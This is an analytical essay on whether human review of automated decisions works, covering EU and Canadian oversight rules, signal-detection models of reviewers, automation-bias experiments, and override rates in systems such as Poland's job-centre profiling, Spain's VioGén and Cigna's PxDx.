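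Under Article 26, the agency, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor how the system operates. Of the four conditions for corrective power, these duties cover authority well and knowledge in part. Only "support" could cover the reviewer's time, and the article sets no limit on her caseload. An agency could train one caseworker thoroughly, give her full power to override and send her all 590 flags in a week. In a 40-hour week, she would have about four minutes for each flag, which isn't long enough to phone an employer and wait for payslips. An inspector could argue that this is inadequate support, but couldn't cite a figure in the law.

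The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, softened the Act's training duty in one respect. Article 4, which covers the AI literacy of staff in general, now requires organisations to take measures to support that literacy but expressly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level. Legal 500 describes this as an obligation of means rather than result. The Omnibus didn't change Article 26's separate requirement that the people who oversee high-risk systems be competent, and the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

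The Omnibus mainly postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. If the benefits agency installed its fraud software in November 2027 and left the design unchanged, it could use the software for more than two and a half years before Articles 14 and 26 applied. In the meantime, its claimants would depend more heavily on the GDPR and on how broadly courts interpret the word "solely" in it.

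### How Canada turns answers into a duty

Canada's federal government relies more on scoring. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production, and then to apply the requirements that match the result. The directive avoids the loophole in rules that cover only "solely" automated decisions. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it also covers systems that assist an officer, including when the officer makes the final decision.

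The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a page dated 28 May 2026, gives the current scoring rule. Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and answers to the mitigation questions add up to at most 77. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score to get the current score. Otherwise, the current score is the raw score.

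The current score, as a percentage, then determines the impact level. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above. These appear to be percentages of the 169 available points.

Suppose a Canadian department used the fraud software and its answers produced the following invented scores.

| Risk area | Score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
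| System | 7 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 34 | 52 |
| Data | 25 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 95 | 169 |

A raw score of 95 is 56% of the maximum, which puts a project at Level III, or "high impact". If the department has 61 of the 77 mitigation points (79%), it gets no deduction and the project stays at Level III. If it has 62 (just over 80%), the tool takes 15% off the raw score, leaving 80.75, or 48% of the maximum, and the project falls to Level II, "moderate impact".

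That one point can decide whether a caseworker has to be involved. The 2021 version of the directive, which Green quotes, required "specific human intervention points" and a final decision by a human when a decision's impact was high or very high. The department would have needed its caseworker at Level III, but this rule would not have applied at Level II, so the software might have been able to stop payments alone. According to the Secretariat's 2026 page, the extent of human involvement still varies with the level.

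Relaxing one safeguard can be sensible when others are strong. A good appeals process, for example, might help honest claimants more than a hurried caseworker would. The deduction is also hard to get. Consultation is worth only 10 points, so to qualify, a project needs at least 52 of the 67 points for other measures, which cover data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. A system with the maximum raw score would stay at Level IV even with the deduction.

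The difficulty is that the points are interchangeable. A measure that protects claimants' personal data counts towards the same total as one that helps them to challenge a wrong flag. The sixty-second point could come from de-identifying records, which is worth doing but wouldn't return a payment to anyone. The deduction also rewards the measures that a department reports having in place, whatever those measures achieve. (The extra safeguards that the directive prescribes for each level are a separate matter, and carrying them out doesn't lower the level.)

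Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it means that the less a department knows, the lighter its duties can be. If the department couldn't answer questions about its data that would have added 12 points, its raw score would be 83 instead of 95. That is 49%, or Level II, even without a deduction for mitigation. The department has to complete the assessment again before production, when it should know more, and publish the final results, so outsiders who read them can notice an implausible answer.

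A risk assessment can lead to few oversight duties. One of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a system that helps organise work on claims. It had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction, and came out at Level I. The requirements for that level list "None" for both peer review and notice to the people affected. This may be right for a low-impact system. But the requirements depend only on the level, so once that is fixed, what the department wrote about performance doesn't change them.

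The Canadian rules require departments to test systems, monitor their outcomes and offer people a way to challenge decisions at every level. But the rules seem to have lacked a standard for a good enough result. In parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, someone who had worked on the directive recalled that people putting it into practice looked for the standard they had to meet, and that nobody had developed one.

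### Why the wording is so general

There are good reasons why lawmakers usually don't write the missing numbers into the law.

Annex III alone covers eight areas, from exam grading to border control. Four minutes may be plenty to check whether software has read a form correctly but far too little to decide whether a family loses its income, so a single caseload limit would be too strict for some reviewers and too loose to help others. A required override rate would be worse, because the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong. An ideal reviewer would override 84% of the benefits agency's flags, but only 2% of the flags from a system that gets one in fifty wrong. A law requiring 10% in both cases would let the first reviewer ignore most errors and make the second reverse correct decisions.

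Numbers also go out of date. If the agency bought better software, a limit written for the old software might make no sense, and amending a statute can take years. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" lets the duty change with the system. General wording can also cover evasions that nobody foresaw. An agency could meet a four-minute minimum by keeping files open on idle screens, but it would have trouble arguing that its reviewer had the necessary support.

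This defence depends on somebody filling in the details later. In the EU, most of them are meant to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A high-risk system that conforms to these standards is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed their first deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, appeared in October 2026, while the rest were still under development.

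Better standards might still solve much of the problem. A standard for benefits software could require agencies to measure how many planted errors their caseworkers catch and how many correct flags they wrongly clear. But it could equally restate the general requirements at greater length and call for a documented training plan and an override procedure. An organisation that followed such a standard would have a presumption in its favour as well as a file of records. A standards committee might also end up deciding how many honest people may lose their payments for each fraud caught, which is a political choice.

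A statute could leave the acceptable error rate and caseload to each field but still require every agency to state its own figures, explain them and report what its reviewers corrected. Green would go further and require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. Under either rule, the benefits agency would have to find out how many of the 495 wrong flags its caseworker catches, which none of the duties above clearly requires.

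## Can a reviewer detect the system's mistakes?

In most experiments, reviewers catch some of a system's mistakes and adopt others. The number of mistakes the benefits agency's caseworker would catch depends on how different wrong and correct flags look to her, and on how much doubt she needs before she overrides one. An agency that confuses the two may fix the wrong one. For example, it might train her on fraud patterns when she already suspects most of the wrong flags but is afraid to override them.

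### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, quantifies each of these. Gaube and colleagues apply it to people who monitor AI systems.

Suppose every file leaves the caseworker with some doubt about the flag. Wrong flags raise more doubt on average than correct ones, but the amounts overlap because some honest claimants keep messy records and some frauds keep tidy ones. In the basic version of the model, her doubt follows a bell curve of the same width for each kind of flag. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this version for people working with a decision aid. Her sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 she can't tell wrong flags from correct ones. Her criterion, written c, is the amount of doubt at which she starts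 to override, measured from the midpoint between the averages. At c = 0 she is neutral, and a positive c means she is reluctant to override.

If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

- share of wrong flags she overrides = Φ(d′/2 − c)
- share of correct flags she overrides = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A caseworker with a modest sensitivity of d′ = 1 and a neutral criterion would override Φ(0.5) = 69.1% of the 495 wrong flags and Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% of the 95 correct ones. She would confirm 153 wrong flags (495 × 0.309) and override 29 correct ones (95 × 0.309), for a total of 182 errors, compared with 495 without review.

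Now suppose she sees the same evidence but is reluctant to override, with c = 1. She overrides only Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% of the wrong flags and Φ(−1.5) = 6.7% of the correct ones. She confirms 342 wrong flags and overrides 6 correct ones, which makes about 349 errors (the separate counts are rounded). Tossing a coin for each flag would leave about 295. She still overrides 159 flags, 27% of the total, and a manager who saw that figure might think she was being quite strict with the software.

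| Reviewer | Wrong flags confirmed | Correct flags overridden | Total errors | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 495 | 0 | 495 | 0% |
| d′ = 1, reluctant (c = 1) | 342 | 6 | 349 | 27% |
| d′ = 1, neutral (c = 0) | 153 | 29 | 182 | 63% |
| d′ = 2, reluctant (c = 1) | 248 | 2 | 250 | 42% |
| d′ = 2, neutral (c = 0) | 79 | 15 | 94 | 73% |

Reluctance can cancel out a reviewer's skill at spotting errors. In the table, the reluctant caseworker with d′ = 2 leaves more errors uncorrected than the neutral caseworker with d′ = 1.

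A neutral criterion isn't necessarily the best one either. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out how the best criterion depends on how common each kind of case is, on sensitivity, and on the harm each error does. For the caseworker, the best criterion is c = ln(β)/d′, where β is the ratio of correct flags to wrong ones, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from overriding a correct flag to the harm from confirming a wrong one.

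If both kinds of error are equally bad, β is 95/495, or 0.19, and with d′ = 1 the best criterion is −1.65. The reviewer would then override 97% of all flags and leave about 91 errors. Clearing every flag unread would leave 95, so at this level of sensitivity her judgement would prevent only about four errors, and the agency would do nearly as well to ignore its software.

The agency may consider one error worse than the other. The neutral criterion is best if paying a fraudster is about five times as bad as stopping an honest person's payment, and c = 1 is best if it is about fourteen times as bad. The reluctant caseworker therefore acts as if the ratio were fourteen to one, although perhaps nobody in the agency chose that ratio.

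Some deference to a system is reasonable. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person who works with an alarm should be more willing to conclude that something is wrong when the alarm has sounded than when it hasn't. A flag should therefore make the caseworker more suspicious of the claimant, but it shouldn't convince her that the claim is fraudulent, since only 16% of flagged claims are.

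### What wrong advice does to a reviewer

Automation bias can reduce a caseworker's sensitivity, if she stops reading the file once she sees a flag, or raise her criterion, if she reads the file but then defers to the software. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out, a single accuracy score can't distinguish these cases, though they need opposite remedies.

Researchers first described the bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who monitored a simulated flight with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce and followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* uses the usual names for these mistakes, omission errors and commission errors. The caseworker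 makes a commission error when confirming a wrong flag.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that found a very large effect among doctors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. They saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

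| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience more than doubled the share of correct readings when the advice was wrong, but even the very experienced radiologists misread most of those cases. Because both columns come from readings with a suggestion on the screen, the gap between them combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and doesn't show how these radiologists would have done alone.

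The same limit applies to a more recent trial with a language model. *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised test of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered error-free recommendations, while for the other the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and those with flawed advice 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Half of the flawed group's cases came with good advice, so the effect on the other half may have been nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician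 notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study that did measure a baseline. Wrong advice made the 223 health professionals significantly less accurate than they were unaided. This is stronger evidence of harm, because they would have been right more often without the system.

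Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered each question alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

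The most useful cases for assessing oversight are those where the physician and the model disagreed and one of them was right. Physicians kept their own correct answer 64.6% of the time when the model was wrong, and kept their own wrong answer 35.7% of the time when the model was right. If rejecting the model's answer counts as an override, these rates correspond to a rather weak sensitivity (d′ of about 0.74) and a criterion almost exactly at zero, meaning the physicians had almost no bias toward accepting or rejecting the model's answer. They still gave up about a third of their correct answers when the model contradicted them.

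### Biased recommendations

A reviewer can also miss mistakes that affect a whole group of people. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) with 528 online participants in the United States, who screened résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, a participant had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified résumés were of similar quality.

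Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When a system favoured one group, they mostly followed its recommendations. For high-status jobs, a moderately biased system recommended white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time. When the system recommended only one group, participants favoured that group in about 90% of cases. This happened whether the bias matched or contradicted American racial stereotypes.

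Because the candidates were equally qualified, no single recommendation was wrong, and the bias was visible only as a pattern over many choices. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a caseworker would notice that a flag is based on a mistaken income figure. It does suggest that reviewing outputs one at a time is a poor way to catch discrimination, since each biased output can look reasonable.

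The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got a rather different result with professionals. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to return, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

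One group of professionals chose between applicants without a model's grades. Another saw grades from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. Even when the model graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

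Gaudeul and colleagues describe their participants as averse to algorithms rather than subject to automation bias. But the generic model, which was discriminatory, changed the outcome. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women, those with the fair model favoured neither gender, and those with the generic model discriminated against women. A reviewer can ignore much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because small influences in the same direction add up over many decisions.

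It isn't clear why Wilson's participants copied the system so closely and the professionals didn't. The professionals had money at stake and had stated their own preferences just before they chose, which may have encouraged them to stand by those preferences. They also saw grades for each characteristic instead of a plain recommendation. Neither experiment varied these features, so any of them could explain the difference.

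Reviewers might also be selective, following advice when it fits a stereotype and resisting it otherwise, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this in the Netherlands, and also compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert. In the larger one, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. But this pattern disappeared when the experiment was repeated with 1,345 civil servants. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, was recent at the time, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest it had made officials more alert to discrimination.

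That explanation is plausible, but it came after the result. The Joint Research Centre's data also offer only limited support for selective adherence. Professionals who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant chose that kind more often, but this tendency was no stronger with a model than without one.

In 2019, before his survey of oversight policies, Green ran an experiment with Chen in which participants judged criminal defendants from a pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), participants who saw the score anchored on it, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

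### Explanations, training and warnings

One remedy is to show the reviewer why the system produced its output. The EDPS recommends that systems give a clear rationale and a confidence score. If the caseworker could see that a flag was based on one month of overtime, she would know which payslip to ask for.

Studies conflict on whether explanations help reviewers. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* reports a benefit, but only four radiologists took part. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy. Visual explanations didn't remove the effect, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark paper on AI second opinions in medicine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong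 recommendations.

The dermatology study suggests why. Physicians who had been wrong adopted the model's correct answer in 76.9% of cases when they thought at least one source supported it, compared with 34% when no source seemed to. But physicians who had been right kept their answer over the model's wrong one in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when the wrong answer seemed to have support, compared with 23 of 25 (92%) when it didn't. In signal detection terms, apparent support moved the criterion from about −0.9 to about 0.6, a large shift towards accepting the model's answer, right or wrong. Sensitivity was no higher with apparent support and may have been lower, though that estimate is very rough because there were so few cases.

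Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive citations at random, so the harder questions may have produced both misleading sources and weaker convictions. Still, the pattern makes sense because sources carry information. The model was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and 65.8% of the others. A physician who trusts a well-supported answer will usually be right, but she will have little protection against wrong answers that come with convincing sources.

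Explanations probably help most when the reviewer can check them against something else. The evidence in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* suggests this, since people defer more when an output is harder to verify independently. An explanation that sends the caseworker to a payslip could help her tell correct outputs from wrong ones, while one that just fluently restates the software's reasoning may only make her more comfortable confirming them.

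Training hasn't solved the problem either. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice, but the study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without it. Sterz and colleagues found that neither training nor confidence scores consistently helped in earlier research.

Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test before they screened résumés. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Participants who took the test first made choices about 13% less in line with stereotypes, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Scepticism did not reliably protect people either. Participants who called the recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white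 candidates for high-status jobs when the system recommended only non-white ones.

Warnings that a system may be biased seem weak on their own. The Joint Research Centre told its professionals that the generic model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much an applicant gained or lost for being a man or a woman. The professionals therefore had something close to the awareness that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but they followed the generic model as much as the fair one, and their choices still discriminated against women.

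A more specific warning did better in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case that showed how reliable the recommendation seemed. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the range of plausible effects was wide, from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

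The traffic light averaged ratings from three other language models, so it gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations were wrong. That evidence could raise their sensitivity, whereas a general warning to be careful mostly moves the criterion. However, the physicians received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light would also help less when all the models made the same mistake.

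### When people improve on the system

An oversight requirement adds a person to a system, so the relevant comparison is between the system with a reviewer and the system alone. Many medical trials instead compare doctors using a system with doctors working without it. A trial can show that doctors do better with the system, but also that doctors using the system do no better than the system alone, which is a discouraging result for oversight.

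In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), fifty physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, either with ordinary resources alone or with a language model as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. On these cases, most of the model's advantage disappeared when a physician made the final decision.

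Later trials have shown better results for physicians using AI. *AI Consilium* describes a 2025 trial on managing patients in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and a 2026 trial in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave its opinion before or after the physician's. In both trials, the physician and the model together still didn't clearly beat the model alone. Meta-analyses from 2026 also find that clinicians with a language model do better on average than those without one, though the effects vary widely and the included studies have a substantial risk of bias.

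*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments across many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came in tasks where participants made decisions, and results were more promising when they created content, such as writing. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI to begin with, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

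The same pattern can arise in a signal detection model. If the neutral caseworker with d′ = 1 reviewed a much better system, in which only 12 of the 590 flags were wrong, she would correct about 8 of those and overturn about 178 of the 578 correct flags. The agency would then have about 182 errors instead of 12. If both kinds of error were equally bad, she would do best to confirm practically every flag, and her review would correct almost no mistakes. Encouraging her to override more flags would make the results worse. She could help only if she became much better at recognising wrong flags.

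A reviewer can detect a mistake by knowing something the system doesn't. A caseworker who can phone an employer, for example, can get information beyond the data that led the software to a wrong result. The professionals whom the Joint Research Centre interviewed similarly thought they could judge an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities better than a model could, but the experiment didn't test whether they were right.

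Designers can also change what they ask of the reviewer. Sterz and colleagues cite work on systems that, when unsure, propose a short list of possible answers for the person to choose from. For certain tasks, this made the combined decisions of person and system more accurate. It wouldn't suit the agency's current software, since a flag has only two possible answers, but the software could at least refer uncertain claims to a caseworker without making a recommendation.

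### What a laboratory task leaves out

Experimenters need enough errors to measure, so they make errors common. In the mammography study, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and half the recommendations available to the physicians given flawed advice were wrong too. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, tested radiologists on a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. Reviewers who see errors this often have a chance to become suspicious, but someone who watches a reliable system for months may not. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that the ability to oversee a system decays precisely when the system is good.

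The benefits agency is in the opposite situation, because five of every six flags are wrong. Its caseworker could learn to distrust them quite quickly if somebody told her how her cases turned out. Several professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre complained that they never got such feedback on either their own decisions or the model's.

The experiments also differ from real work in caseload. The physicians in Pakistan had twelve and a half minutes per case, and the dermatology study gave each participant 16 questions. Nobody in these experiments reviewed 590 cases in a week. The MedPath registry entry for the Pakistan trial lists time pressure, incentives that reward speed, and fatigue over long shifts among the factors that can worsen automation bias in practice, but the trial didn't vary any of them. If these factors matter as much as they seem to, reviewers would perform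 worse at work than they did in the experiments.

Other differences could favour the working reviewer. Many participants in Wilson's experiment had little or no experience of hiring, and a wrong choice hurt nobody. A caseworker who knows that a family may miss its rent might read more carefully, though she might equally worry about letting a fraud through. She can also ask questions. Most of the randomised medical evidence on language models uses fixed written cases, as *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out, so physicians in those studies can't examine the patient to settle a disagreement with the model.

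A little evidence comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists received help from a chatbot. To check whether these specialists had copied its assessments, the researchers trained a classifier to tell their clinical notes from those of specialists without it. The classifier did hardly better than guessing, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This counts against wholesale copying in that clinic, but the notes would also look alike if the specialists had mostly ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments usually matched what they would have written anyway. The comparison also doesn't show what the specialists did when the chatbot was wrong.

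## How often does review change the outcome in systems in use?

Clerks in Polish job centres changed just under 1% of the results they reviewed, and Spanish police officers reportedly change about 5%. Child welfare call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, went against about a third of their software's strongest recommendations. It is hard to tell from these override rates alone how well review corrects errors, because most records don't show which outputs were wrong. In Allegheny, a software fault made it possible to identify some of the wrong outputs.

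### Near-total acceptance in Poland and Spain

The Polish system sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using 24 items of information about each person. According to *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, eight items came from registration, such as age, disability and time out of work. The clerk collected the rest in an interview at the computer, matching each answer to an option on a fixed list. The list for the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. The software then calculated a profile, which the clerk could accept or change. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software recorded every change, and the clerk was supposed to type in a justification.

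The profile determined what help a person could apply for. About two thirds of people were in the second profile, which received the most resources, and around 30% were in the third, for which job centres had little to offer. AlgorithmWatch cites "early statistics" in which clerks changed the result in just under one in 100 cases. It doesn't say who collected them or when, so the figure may not hold for all five years of the system's use. In many job centres the computer's result was in effect the decision, while in others it was one part of a broader assessment. The average of about 1% could therefore combine a few offices that overrode results fairly often with many that never did.

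Some evidence suggests that clerks accepted nearly every profile for reasons other than agreement. In a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to end up in the third profile. AlgorithmWatch attributes the low override rate mostly to lack of time, but also to fear of supervisors. Still, a clerk could find profiling useless without thinking that a particular person belonged in another profile.

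The override rate may also miss some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who wanted a different profile could have chosen a different answer from the list, and the log would have shown an accepted result. AlgorithmWatch mentions that clerks may sometimes have adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person expected, but doesn't explain how.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data the system used. The ruling had little to do with how the system's outcomes were reviewed, but it led the government to decide to abolish the system by December 2019.

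In Spain, police use VioGén, an Interior Ministry system, to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again after she reports him. The software weights the answers to a questionnaire to produce a risk level. That level affects her protection, which ranges from occasional discreet checks by officers at the lowest levels to an alarm button at the highest. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* explains that officers can raise the level by hand if they see more danger.

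Police officers using VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, reportedly leave the risk level it assigns unchanged 95% of the time. Many accounts repeat this figure, but most seem to trace back to the same source. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) takes it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. AlgorithmWatch also cites a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) cites Eticas. A New York Times report, reprinted in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), attributes the figure to Spanish officials, who may have had newer data or been repeating the old number.

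Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score alone, which is a different claim. A 5% change rate could mean that every officer changes one score in twenty, or that one officer in twenty changes every score. Eticas couldn't check, because it had no access to the system's data. It had offered the ministry a free internal audit, which never took place. It also notes that most studies of VioGén come from researchers who helped develop the system.

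The Interior Ministry's figures on repeat violence make it possible to estimate the most that officers' changes could have achieved. About 14% of the women whom the software rated at low risk later reported further harm, as did about 8% of those it rated at negligible risk. Suppose officers raised 5% of the low ratings, always picked women who were in real danger, and protected them completely. Out of 1,000 women with a low rating, they would have saved 50 from further harm, while 140 still suffered it. Review would then have prevented 50 of 190 cases, or about a quarter. The true share is probably lower, since no officer picks correctly every time. (Officers may also change low ratings more or less often than they change ratings in general.)

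The New York Times also found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. This doesn't show how often low ratings are wrong, because the review covered only women who were killed. If most women receive low ratings, many of those killed will have had low ratings even if the software ranks danger fairly well.

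A Spanish law from 2015 provides for supervision and auditing of administrative decisions that software makes alone. VioGén falls outside this rule because an officer takes part. Eticas cites the 95% figure to argue that systems like VioGén should also face compulsory independent audits. This seems reasonable even if officers are right to accept most scores, since outsiders currently have no good way to check whether they are.

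### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Review times can provide evidence that override rates don't, because a reviewer can't weigh documents that she had no time to open.

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a process at the American health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of acceptable reasons for a test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign the denial. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

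A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace of 50 claims in ten seconds. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's statement that a doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time. At the average of 1.2 seconds each, a batch of 50 takes one minute. In that minute, the doctor might have glanced at every claim, or clicked through 48 and looked harder at two. Either way she couldn't have read many medical records, and former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see any.

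Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", that speeds up payment for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said it pays the vast majority of these claims automatically, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims. It added that patients have already had the treatment when PxDx is used, and that doctors in its network shouldn't bill them if it refuses to pay. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which sets out both sides' positions in a lawsuit, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It said its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

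Cigna's percentages don't show whether the doctors corrected anything. Even if PxDx denials are under 1% of all claims, the doctors may have signed nearly every denial the software proposed. According to former Cigna doctors, the spreadsheet ProPublica saw listed only denials, so it can't be used to calculate an override rate.

Whether a second or two is enough depends on what the doctor is supposed to decide. If she only has to confirm that a diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list, she can do it quickly, but the software has already done it. If she has to decide whether a patient needed the test, she may need his records. ProPublica reported the case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent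 reviewer read his medical record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. The first denial was wrong about medical need, though it may have been correct under the coverage list.

Journalists chose this case, so it doesn't show how often such denials are wrong. Appeals wouldn't show it either, because few patients make them. In one internal document, Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, nobody would look again at 285,000 out of 300,000 denials.

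Even a review 200 times as long as 1.2 seconds can be too short. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for a prior authorisation (the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment). Some medical directors complained that they couldn't do these cases well in that time.

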